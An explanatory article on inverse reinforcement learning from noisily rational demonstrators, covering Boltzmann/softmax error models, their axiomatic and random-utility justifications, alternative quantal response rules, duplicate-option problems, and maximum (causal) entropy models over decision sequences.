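# Inverse reinforcement learning from noisily rational agents: Boltzmann and quantal response models of error

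## Inferring what an agent wants when it makes mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the area of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores every step, and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer is given the behaviour and infers the reward function. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, but mostly from single decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, as Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. In a sequence, an action may be worth taking only for what it makes possible later.

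Biologists use inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks whose reward they can't satisfactorily specify by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is a Google Maps model, which learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. In AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has been the most notable advocate of using it to learn human values, according to a post by Steinhardt and Evans on the AI Alignment Forum.

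The demonstrator, the agent being observed, is usually a person, and people make mistakes. An observer therefore needs an error model (many papers say "behavioural model"), which is an assumption about how a reward function leads to behaviour, including mistakes. The most common error model is some version of the softmax rule, under which the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions and rarely makes serious mistakes.

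### A lunch break as a decision process

Ana has an hour for lunch. She can go to the dependable but dull canteen downstairs, or walk to a noodle shop she likes much better, though it is closed one day in five. Researchers model such situations as Markov decision processes, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation and choice.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
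|---|---|---|---|
| At the desk | Go to the canteen | At the canteen | 0 |
| At the desk | Walk to the noodle shop | Shop open (80%) or shut (20%) | −1 |
| At the canteen | Eat | Lunch over | 5 |
| Shop open | Eat | Lunch over | 10 |
| Shop open | Turn back | Lunch over | 0 |
| Shop shut | Turn back | Lunch over | 0 |

The situations in the left-hand column are the states, and the things Ana can do in them are the actions. The transitions are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns the numbers on the right, which are Ana's valuations and which an observer cannot see. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%.

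A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it now and then following a specified policy. If Ana behaves optimally from then on, the canteen has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the noodle shop has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 6.2. The optimal policy is therefore to walk to the shop and eat there if it is open.

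The value of an action depends on how well the agent will act afterwards. Suppose Ana loses patience with the queue and turns back from the open shop half the time. The walk is then worth only −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.5 × 10) = 2.6, and she would do better to go downstairs. Error models differ in the policy they assume for these later actions.

### The inverse problem

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". The observer usually knows the states, actions, transitions and discount factor. The observer also sees either the demonstrator's whole policy or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded trajectories, and looks for a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust quote the two uses Ng and Russell had in mind, which were modelling how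 humans and animals learn and giving an artificial agent a reward with which it can "behave successfully in a particular domain".

Ng and Russell's paper centres on the problem that too many reward functions pass the test. If every reward in the table is zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including whatever Ana does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function trivial if all policies do equally well under it. The zero reward is the simplest case. Many non-trivial reward functions also fit. For example, Ana would make the same choices if noodles were worth 20 to her instead of 10.

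Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Among the rewards that fit, they picked one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This turns the search into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The tie-breaker is sensible and excludes the zero reward, but it is a heuristic, and Ana's behaviour gives no reason to think that her real reward is the one with the sharpest separation.

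### What a single slip does

Suppose an observer watches Ana for 30 working days. On 29 of them she walks to the noodle shop. On the remaining day she is distracted and follows a colleague to the canteen.

A Bayesian observer scores each candidate reward function R by its prior plausibility times the probability of each recorded action a in its state s:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

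If the observer assumes Ana is perfectly optimal, choosing the canteen has probability zero under her true reward, because 4.5 is less than 6.2. That one zero factor makes the whole product zero, so the observer has to rule out the true reward, however many more noodle lunches they see.

The remaining candidate rewards must make both choices at the desk optimal, so the canteen and the noodle shop must have exactly equal Q-values, even though the demonstrator chose noodles 29 times. This would hold if a canteen lunch were worth about 6.9 instead of 5. If a demonstrator slips often enough to try every action in every state at least once, every action has to be optimal everywhere. Only the trivial rewards are then left, so an observer who insists on optimality would conclude that the demonstrator does not care about anything.

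Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in econometrics, where it is called statistical degeneracy. An optimal policy picks a single action in each state unless two actions tie exactly. But real data contain different choices in the same state, which is "something the model cannot explain".

The earliest algorithms did not multiply out these probabilities. They looked for a reward under which the demonstration beats every alternative by some margin. Ana's true reward fails this test, because under it thirty noodle lunches are worth more than her thirty days with the slip included. Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that margin methods assume the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative, when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. Rawat and Rust count this among the reasons why the field moved to probabilistic methods. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement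 Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved more generally that inference assuming optimality is not robust to any misspecification, while inference from the softmax rule tolerates many kinds. Misspecification here means a mismatch between the assumed error model and the demonstrator's real behaviour.

### Error models

The obvious fix is to give mistakes some probability. If Ana takes the worse option one day in twenty, her thirty-day record has a probability of 0.95²⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.011, under her true reward. Under a reward that makes the two lunches tie, she in effect tosses a coin each day, and the probability is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. The record is therefore roughly twelve million times more likely under the true reward. The zero reward also no longer fits every record, because someone who gains nothing from any choice should choose at random, and Ana plainly does not.

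A flat rate of one in twenty makes a trivial mistake as likely as a disastrous one, which is hard to believe of people. The error models in actual use tie mistakes to Q-values, if they allow mistakes at all. According to Skalse and Abate, most current algorithms rely on one of three:

- Optimality: the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q-value.
- Softmax on Q-values, or Boltzmann rationality: the demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its Q-value), where the Q-value supposes perfect behaviour afterwards and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the better action wins.
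- Maximum causal entropy: the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness at every step, which again produces softmax choice, but over values that take the demonstrator's own later randomness into account.

All of these error models are crude. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They also cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions. Still, a method needs some error model, which it must either assume, as most do, or learn from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) makes this point in explaining its choice to learn the model.

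### Copying behaviour and learning values

How much harm a poor error model does depends on how the inferred reward will be used. The reward need not be right if the user only wants a machine that drives, walks or stacks boxes about as well as the person who demonstrated the task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's when measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

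Suppose Ana's reward is a weighted sum of two known features: minutes walked and bowls of noodles eaten. A machine that produces the same expected discounted total of each feature gets the same expected discounted reward as Ana, whatever her weights are, so it doesn't need to know them. It will also reproduce her trip to the canteen, but that hardly matters for imitation.

Other users want to know what the demonstrator values, which has always been economists' aim. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The tax has varied so little that past data are a poor guide to what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could make most Danes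 better off, raise more revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions. The claim about who would be better off depends on how accurately the buyers' preferences were estimated.

A machine can improve on a demonstrator's decisions only if it can distinguish the parts of the behaviour to keep from those to discard, and in inverse reinforcement learning it relies on the error model to do this. On the day Ana ate at the canteen, she may have slipped, or it may have been raining, which would have made the canteen the better choice. Econometricians usually explain varied choices in the second way, as optimal responses to something that the agent sees and the observer does not. A forecaster can ignore the difference and put the chance of a canteen lunch at one in thirty, but an assistant whose job is to help Ana get the lunch she wants should speak up if she is about to slip and keep quiet if it is raining.

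Improving predictive accuracy does not reliably fix a bad error model. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a small flaw elsewhere in it might lower its accuracy below 99%, and choosing the more accurate model would then select the wrong reward. The error becomes apparent when a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it.

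One could object that in real life the details would reveal the goal, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans grant that this is reasonable, and answer with a precedent from language modelling. Models built on the tree structure of grammar predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple chain, even though linguistic theory supports trees. This is only an analogy, but it shows that the model closer to the underlying mechanism can predict less accurately.

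In Steinhardt and Evans's other example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it both predict his behaviour accurately across a wide range of hypothetical situations. More data of the same kind will not show which theory is correct, and Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard algorithms would fail to find a person's true values even with unlimited observations from randomly varied situations. People judge such cases using what they know about addiction, but that knowledge is difficult to turn into formal assumptions. One proposal is to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, on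 the premise that such choices better reflect their real values. Steinhardt and Evans consider turning this into a workable and safe algorithm an open problem.

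## The softmax choice rule and its justifications

The softmax rule converts the values of a set of options into the probabilities with which someone chooses them. If option i has value vᵢ, then

P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / [exp(βv₁) + exp(βv₂) + … + exp(βvₙ)]

Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the middle row below.

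| | Option worth 2 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| β = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| β = 2 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

Only differences in value affect the choice probabilities, because adding the same amount to every value multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The odds of one option over another are exp(β × the difference in value), so at β = 1 each extra point of value multiplies the odds by 2.72. Ana's walk to the noodle shop was worth 6.2 and the canteen 4.5. With β = 2, she would mistakenly choose the canteen about one day in 31, close to her actual record of one in 30. The size of β depends on the units of value, since doubling every value and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged.

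Economists call this rule the multinomial logit model. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of a system being in each of its possible energy states. In that setting, β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. Many other formulas also favour better options, but several derivations support this one. They start from different assumptions and explain the randomness differently.

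### Luce's axiom

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce began by assuming that choice probabilities satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Suppose a diner picks soup three times as often as salad when they are the only items on the menu. Adding a sandwich may draw choices away from both, but under IIA the diner must still pick soup three times as often as salad.

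Let the weight w(x) be the odds of choosing x over a fixed reference option, which can be any option. If soup has a weight of 6 and salad has a weight of 2, IIA makes soup three times as likely as salad on every menu that offers both, whether or not the reference option is on it. Since the probabilities on a menu add up to one, the probability of choosing x is w(x) divided by the sum of the weights on that menu. Writing w(x) as exp(v(x)) gives the softmax formula.

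That last step is only relabelling. Any positive number is the exponential of some number, so v(x) is the logarithm of how popular x is. Inverse reinforcement learning needs the stronger claim that the v's are Q-values that come from a reward function. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, reaches this claim by assuming that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values and increase with it.

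Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing one option over another that is worth d less. Suppose a is worth 1 more than b, and b is worth 1 more than c. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so ψ(2) = ψ(1) × ψ(1). In general, ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials exp(βd) with β > 0.

The argument needs at least three options. With two, IIA is trivially true, so any increasing function of the difference in value is compatible with it. As Pitis notes, softmax is a natural choice for methods that learn from pairwise comparisons, but IIA alone does not imply it.

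Luce's axiom restricts the pattern of choices without explaining why they are random. It applies equally well to someone who makes mistakes and someone whose tastes change from day to day.

### Random utility

An older line of work puts the randomness into how people score their options. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces it to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person comparing stimuli scores each one as its value plus random noise and picks the highest. The distribution of the noise determines the choice rule. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which leads to the probit rule.

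The softmax rule follows from a different noise distribution. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* starts from the usual assumptions that the noise is independent across options and follows the same extreme value distribution for each. This distribution, also called the Gumbel, is a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail. In its standard form, the probability that the noise ε falls below y is exp(−e^(−y)).

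If each option has the score βvᵢ + εᵢ, and Tᵢ is defined as exp(−score), the option with the highest score has the smallest T. By the Gumbel formula, the probability that Tᵢ exceeds t is exp(−t × exp(βvᵢ)). This is the distribution of the waiting time for a random event, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, that occurs at the rate exp(βvᵢ). When several such events are independent, the probability that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. Dividing the scores by β returns them to the units of value, where the noise is εᵢ/β, so a higher β means less noise.

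McFadden also proved the converse, that if the noise is independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel noise produces Luce's formula. John Yellott proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and such noise, IIA holds exactly when the noise is Gumbel. Anyone who accepts both Luce's axiom and such noise must therefore use the Gumbel distribution.

It is less clear why the noise should be Gumbel. Matějka and McKay wrote in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that "there is not a clear economic or psychological justification" for this assumption. Pitis mentions one possible justification, which is that repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates can, under suitable conditions, produce approximately Gumbel errors. An exact version of this argument for sequences of decisions would have to justify both the noise model and how the noise passes from one step to the next.

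As with Ana's day at the canteen, the noise can be either a mistake or something the observer doesn't see, in this case a passing taste. McFadden observes that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different, fixed utility functions who each choose once. He thinks this appeals to economists because everyone in such a population picks what is best for them, as the classical theory of rational choice assumes.

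### The cost of thinking

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) models an agent that trades the value of a good choice against the resources needed to find it. The paper gives the example of an antelope that would probably be eaten before it finished working out the best possible escape route. The agent starts with default probabilities p⁰ᵢ, which describe what it would do without thinking, and uses resources to move away from them.

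Ortega and Braun derive the penalty for narrowing down the possibilities by assuming that it depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is larger for less probable outcomes. Only a logarithm, −(1/β) log p, satisfies all three assumptions. Narrowing eight equally likely options down to one takes three halvings, so the penalty is three times that of a single halving. The physical model is a gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into half the space takes a fixed amount of work at a given temperature, and each further halving takes the same amount again.

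The agent then chooses probabilities pᵢ to maximise expected value minus cost:

Σ pᵢvᵢ − (1/β) Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p⁰ᵢ)

At the optimum, shifting a small amount of probability from one option to another brings no gain, so vᵢ − (1/β) log(pᵢ/p⁰ᵢ) must be the same for every option. Rearranging gives pᵢ ∝ p⁰ᵢ exp(βvᵢ), which is the softmax rule weighted by the default probabilities. If the defaults are equal, this is the plain softmax rule. As β grows, the penalty on thinking shrinks and the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. At β = 0, the agent keeps its default probabilities. Ortega and Braun also allow negative β, which describes an agent that tends towards the worst option.

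When the defaults are equal, the cost falls as the choice probabilities become more even. The agent in effect maximises expected value plus (1/β) times the entropy of its choices, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. This form is common in machine learning. Rawat and Rust object that, from an economic standpoint, it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They point to Matějka and McKay's work for an interpretation of the entropy term as the cost of information.

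Matějka and McKay study a decision maker who does not know what the options are worth but can ask questions to find out. A firm interviewing job candidates, for example, decides how long to talk to each of them and what to ask. The decision maker may ask anything, but loses utility in proportion to the expected number of yes-or-no questions. The best strategy again produces the weighted softmax rule, where 1/β is the utility lost per unit of information. Here the weights are part of the solution. Each option's weight is the average probability of choosing it, which depends on the decision maker's initial beliefs and on 1/β.

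If the options look alike to the agent beforehand, their weights are equal and the plain softmax rule follows. Otherwise, the agent's choices reflect its prior beliefs as well as the options' values. If one option starts with a quarter of another's weight, an observer using the plain rule will underestimate its value relative to the other by 1.39/β.

This derivation assumes a particular cost function for information, but not a particular noise distribution. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) replaced the standard entropy measure with a broader family and showed that costly information can then produce probit, or any other rule in which people add noise to values and pick the highest total. An information cost therefore supports noisy choice in general, but it supports softmax only when it is based on the standard entropy measure.

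These accounts can predict the same choices but imply different things about how well the person is doing. For the options worth 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1, the formulas above give the following averages.

| Source of the randomness | What the person ends up with | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Value of the chosen option | 1.58 |
| Unobserved tastes, averaging zero | Value plus the taste of the moment | 2.41 |
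| Costly thinking, equal defaults | Value minus the cost of thinking | 1.31 |

Suppose an assistant always hands over the option worth 2. The error-prone person gains 0.42, and the person who finds thinking effortful gains more, because they are also spared that effort. The person with unobserved tastes loses 0.41, because they chose the other options only when those suited them better.

### Axioms for the rule and its entropy bonus

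The entropy bonus conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. In that theory, a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, with no bonus for unpredictability. Pitis resolves the conflict by applying expected utility to randomness that the environment imposes, such as whether the noodle shop is open, and different axioms to the agent's own selection of actions.

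Two of these axioms are already familiar: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and better actions get higher probability. The other two concern the value of the whole menu. Improving an option never makes the menu worse, and an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it (Pitis calls this Value IIA).

Together with the expected utility assumptions, these axioms imply the softmax rule. They also fix the value of a menu as (1/β) log Σ exp(βvᵢ), which equals the expected value of the choice plus 1/β times its entropy. For sequences of decisions, they lead to the soft Bellman equation. At β = 1, the menu with values 2, 1 and 0 is worth 2.41, and removing its best option would reduce that to 1.31, a loss of about 1.09. By the theorem, an option whose removal would cause a loss of L is chosen with probability 1 − exp(−βL),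 which here is 67% and matches the softmax rule.

Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it. The softmax formula follows from the axioms about probabilities alone, and adding Value IIA forces the bonus to be exactly the entropy. Pitis shows that other assumptions could replace Value IIA, such as requiring that a small improvement in an option raise the menu's value in proportion to the option's probability. All of these assumptions tie the value of having options to the probability of choosing them, but none explains why having a choice should be valuable, which Pitis takes as a premise.

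The paper also argues about how an agent should choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people do choose. Its axioms fit some people badly. Suppose someone with a single option worth 2 gains another worth 1. If they choose by softmax at β = 1 and the randomness is error, their average result falls from 2 to 1.73, so the extra option harms them. Under Pitis's axioms, however, the value of the menu rises from 2 to 2.31. The axioms are a defensible standard for designing a machine whose freedom to choose has some value, but they give no reason to expect softmax behaviour from a person who makes mistakes.

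### Other noisy choice rules

Programmers often use a simpler rule, ε-greedy, to make a learning agent explore. The agent takes the best option most of the time, and with a small probability ε it picks at random among the others. This is the flat error rate from Ana's lunch breaks, and it violates IIA. With ε = 10% and options worth 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one nine times as often as the other. If an option worth 2 is added, the first two get 5% each, so their odds fall from nine to one to one to one, although their values haven't changed.

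A quantal response function is any smooth rule that gives better options higher probability. The name comes from "quantal" responses, which are all-or-nothing outcomes such as voting for a candidate or surviving a dose of poison. For two options, McFadden describes a general class of rules in which the probability of choosing one option is F(its value minus the other's), where F can be any cumulative distribution function, meaning a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A normal curve gives probit, a logistic curve gives logit, which is the softmax rule, and the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution gives a rule based on the arctangent. A straight line cut off at 0 and 1 also belongs to this class, but it is not smooth because it has corners where it is cut off.

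These rules give similar choice probabilities when the options are close in value, but diverge when one option is much better. The next table shows the probability of choosing the worse of two options under each rule, scaled to match softmax at a value difference of 1.

| Rule | Difference of 1 | Difference of 3 | Difference of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Probit | 27% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
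| Softmax (logit) | 27% | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| Arctangent | 27% | 11% | 5.9% |

These rules lead to very different conclusions when an observer sees someone choose an option that is supposedly worse by 6. Under probit, such a choice happens about once in 9,000 times, so it is strong evidence that the supposed values are wrong. Under the arctangent rule, it happens once in 17 times and is only weak evidence. The straight-line rule gives it zero probability, so a single slip would again eliminate the true reward.

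Softmax became popular in large part because it is convenient. Its formula is easy to evaluate, whereas probit has no simple formula for three or more options. McFadden reported in 1976 that computing probit probabilities took a lot of computation with four or five options and was impractical beyond that. When value is a weighted sum of known features, the softmax likelihood also has a single peak, so a search for the best-fitting weights cannot get stuck at a worse local maximum.

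### Duplicate options

IIA fails when some options are nearly the same. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax rule gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the distinct answer gets 9%. If the real choice is between two things to say, even odds would make more sense. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection against Luce in 1960. In its best-known version, a commuter is indifferent between a bus and a train, and repainting half the buses a different colour should not make the commuter take the train less often.

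The same flaw misleads an observer who infers values from choices. Suppose a person first decides what to say, with even odds between the distinct answer and the one with ten paraphrases, and then picks a wording at random. The person chooses the distinct answer 50% of the time and each paraphrase 5% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax will conclude from these ten-to-one odds that the distinct answer is worth 2.3/β more than each paraphrase, even though all eleven options are worth the same.

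Switching to another noise distribution does not help as long as the noise is independent. McFadden illustrates this with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. If people split evenly when choosing between the pony and either bicycle alone, a rule based only on average values must treat all three options as equal and give each a third. The plausible split is a half for the pony and a quarter for each bicycle. Simple versions of probit therefore share the problem. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and developed a form of probit in which similar options can have correlated noise.

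The costly-information model handles duplicates better. Matějka and McKay prove that a decision maker who knows in advance that two options have the same payoff treats them as one. In their model, adding an option can also make an existing one more popular, which is a stranger departure from IIA. Suppose option A pays 1 in an unlikely situation and nothing otherwise, while B always pays ½. The decision maker takes B without investigating. Now add option C, which pays a large sum in the likely situation and loses as much in the unlikely one. Finding out which situation holds is now worthwhile, and a decision maker who learns it is the unlikely one will take A. No model in which people add noise to fixed values and choose the highest total can produce this increase in A's popularity.

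The standard fix is the nested logit model, which McFadden introduced in 1978. The analyst sorts similar options into groups called nests. The person chooses between nests by softmax with parameter μ, and within nest k by softmax with parameter βₖ. The value of nest k is (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖvᵢ), summed over the options in the nest.

In Pitis's example, if every answer has a value of zero and the ten paraphrases share one nest, the odds of that nest against the distinct answer are 10 raised to the power μ/βₖ. When μ equals βₖ, the odds are ten to one, as under ordinary softmax. When μ is half of βₖ, they fall to 3.2 to one, which gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 76%. When μ is much smaller than βₖ, the odds are close to even. IIA still holds within each nest.

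Duplicates also affect systems that learn rewards from people's comparisons of answers. Pitis cites Xu and colleagues (2023), who showed that a reward model trained under IIA can systematically misrank answers when one category has many near-duplicates. Pitis suggests grouping answers by meaning and using nested logit, but knows of no one who has developed this for training language models. The analyst would have to decide which options are similar before looking at the choices, and a wrong grouping would also distort the inferred values.

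## Softmax choice over sequences of decisions

To apply the softmax rule to a sequence of decisions, an observer has to assign each action a value, which depends on what the agent does next. An agent that chooses noisily now will presumably choose noisily later. Inverse reinforcement learning has three common ways of handling the agent's later choices, and they can assign different probabilities to the same behaviour under the same reward function.

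### Softmax on optimal Q-values

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the softmax rule to optimal Q-values:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the Q-value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

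Softmax models of sequential decisions assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, so that the observer can multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. They also assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward, which may not hold for someone who is exploring or teaching. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Participants who only had to do the task took efficient routes. Those who had to show another person which colours were safe walked over several safe colours on the way, and sometimes looped between them.

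An agent that follows this rule expects to make no mistakes in its later decisions. With β = 0.1, for instance, Ana would turn back from the open noodle shop 27% of the time, so the walk is worth only 4.3 to her, less than the 4.5 she would get from the canteen. But she values the walk at 6.2, as if she were certain to eat once she got there, so she still chooses it slightly more often than the canteen.

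### Softmax over whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the softmax rule to complete trajectories. If actions have certain outcomes, then

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total reward along the trajectory)

It is as if the agent made one noisy choice among complete plans and then carried out the chosen plan without a slip.

Ziebart and colleagues derived the softmax formula without starting from a theory of how people make mistakes. They supposed that an observer knows the average features of a driver's routes, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes match these averages, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some routes without a basis in the features. When reward is a weighted sum of the features, this choice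 gives the softmax formula.

They used a forking road to show how the trajectory model differs from softmax on optimal Q-values. One branch leads straight to the destination, and the other forks again into two routes. Suppose all three routes are worth 1. The optimal Q-values at the first fork are equal, so an agent that applies softmax to them takes the direct route 50% of the time and each of the others 25%. Under the trajectory model, each route has a probability of one third, so the agent takes the branch with two routes two thirds of the time.

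Ziebart and colleagues consider the 50–25–25 split a defect known as label bias, a term from language processing. Each fork divides probability only among its own branches, so routes that pass through many forks get low probabilities, and the best route may not be the most likely one. Suppose the direct route is worth 1 and the other two 1.2 and 1.1. With β = 1, softmax on optimal Q-values gives the direct route 45% and the best route only 29%. The trajectory model gives them 30% and 37%.

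Ziebart and colleagues compared the models' predictions using GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. The trajectory model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route in 53% of the test trips, compared with 50% for softmax on optimal Q-values. The probabilities it gave to the actual routes were also about 2.9 times higher on average. However, the researchers restricted the trajectory model to a preselected set of reasonably good routes, which may explain part of that gap.

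Giving every route an equal share is not always realistic either. There are 252 shortest routes across a grid of five blocks by five. If a single ring road is as good as each of them, the trajectory model predicts that a driver will take the ring road one time in 253. Most drivers probably don't think of the 252 routes as separate alternatives. This is the problem of duplicate options again. Softmax on optimal Q-values avoids it at the first fork because the Q-values don't depend on how many good routes follow. Whether that is a bias or an advantage depends on how drivers group the routes.

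### Risk-seeking bias

A trajectory can also depend on luck. Ziebart and colleagues first wrote down a formula in which the agent chooses as if it knew in advance how every chance event would turn out. This was too hard to compute in general, so they assumed that luck has little effect on behaviour and used an approximation:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total reward) × the probability of its chance events

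The probability of an action is then proportional to the average of exp(β × total reward) over everything that might follow it. Suppose an agent can have a sure reward of 1 or an even chance of 2 or 0. Both are worth 1 on average. With β = 1, the sure reward has a weight of e, or 2.72, and the gamble has a weight of ½e² + ½, or 4.19. The agent therefore gambles 61% of the time. (The original formula gives 50%, because the agent gambles 73% of the time when it is going to win and 27% of the time when it is going to lose.)

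The bias grows quickly with the size of the prize, because the exponential magnifies large rewards. If the gamble is a 10% chance of 10, its average is still 1, but the agent takes it 99.9% of the time.

An observer who uses this approximation will misread people who do not share the bias. Suppose someone picks the sure 1 and the even gamble equally often because they are worth the same on average. If the observer knows that the sure reward is worth 1 and losing 0, they will conclude that the prize is worth about 1.5, when it is worth 2.

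Rawat and Rust trace the bias to the measure of entropy, which counts the randomness of the environment along with the randomness of the agent's choices. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, explain it another way. The agent behaves as if it could choose the outcome of a chance event by accepting a penalty that depends on how unlikely the outcome is. For an even chance at β = 1, the penalty is 0.69, so the agent in effect chooses among the sure 1, a win worth 1.31 and a loss worth −0.69. Softmax gives the two gambling outcomes a combined probability of 61%.

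### Soft Q-values and the soft Bellman equation

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey removed this bias by requiring that each action depend only on what the agent has seen so far. They again matched the demonstrator's average features and maximised entropy, but they counted only the randomness of each action given the past, which they call causal entropy. The result is the maximum causal entropy model:

P(a | s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

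Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

The last two lines together make up the soft Bellman equation. Its terms work as follows:

- R(s, a) is the reward for the current step.
- Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) is the ordinary average of the next state's value, weighted by the probability of each next state s′. An even chance of 2 or 0 therefore counts as exactly 1.
- γ discounts that average because it lies one step in the future.
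- V(s) is the soft value of a state. In the ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a perfect agent, the value of a state is the highest of its Q-values. Here the log-sum-exp takes the place of the maximum.

The soft value is at least as high as the best Q-value and exceeds it by at most (1/β) log n, where n is the number of actions. The excess reaches this limit when all the actions are equally good, and shrinks to zero as β grows. The soft value has the same formula as the value of a menu under Pitis's axioms, so it includes the entropy bonus.

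If the sequence has a last step, a computer can solve the equations by working backwards from it. If the sequence never ends, the computer can start with any guess for V and apply the equations repeatedly. As Pitis shows, when γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so every guess leads to the same solution.

In the forking-road example, the branch with one route has a soft value of 1 and the branch with two routes has a soft value of log(e + e), or 1.69. The difference of 0.69 makes the odds two to one in favor of the branch with two routes. The table compares the three models at β = 1 with no discounting.

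| Model | Probability of the branch with two equal routes | Probability of the gamble over the sure 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax on optimal Q-values | 50% | 50% |
| Softmax over trajectories (approximation) | 67% | 61% |
| Softmax on soft Q-values | 67% | 50% |

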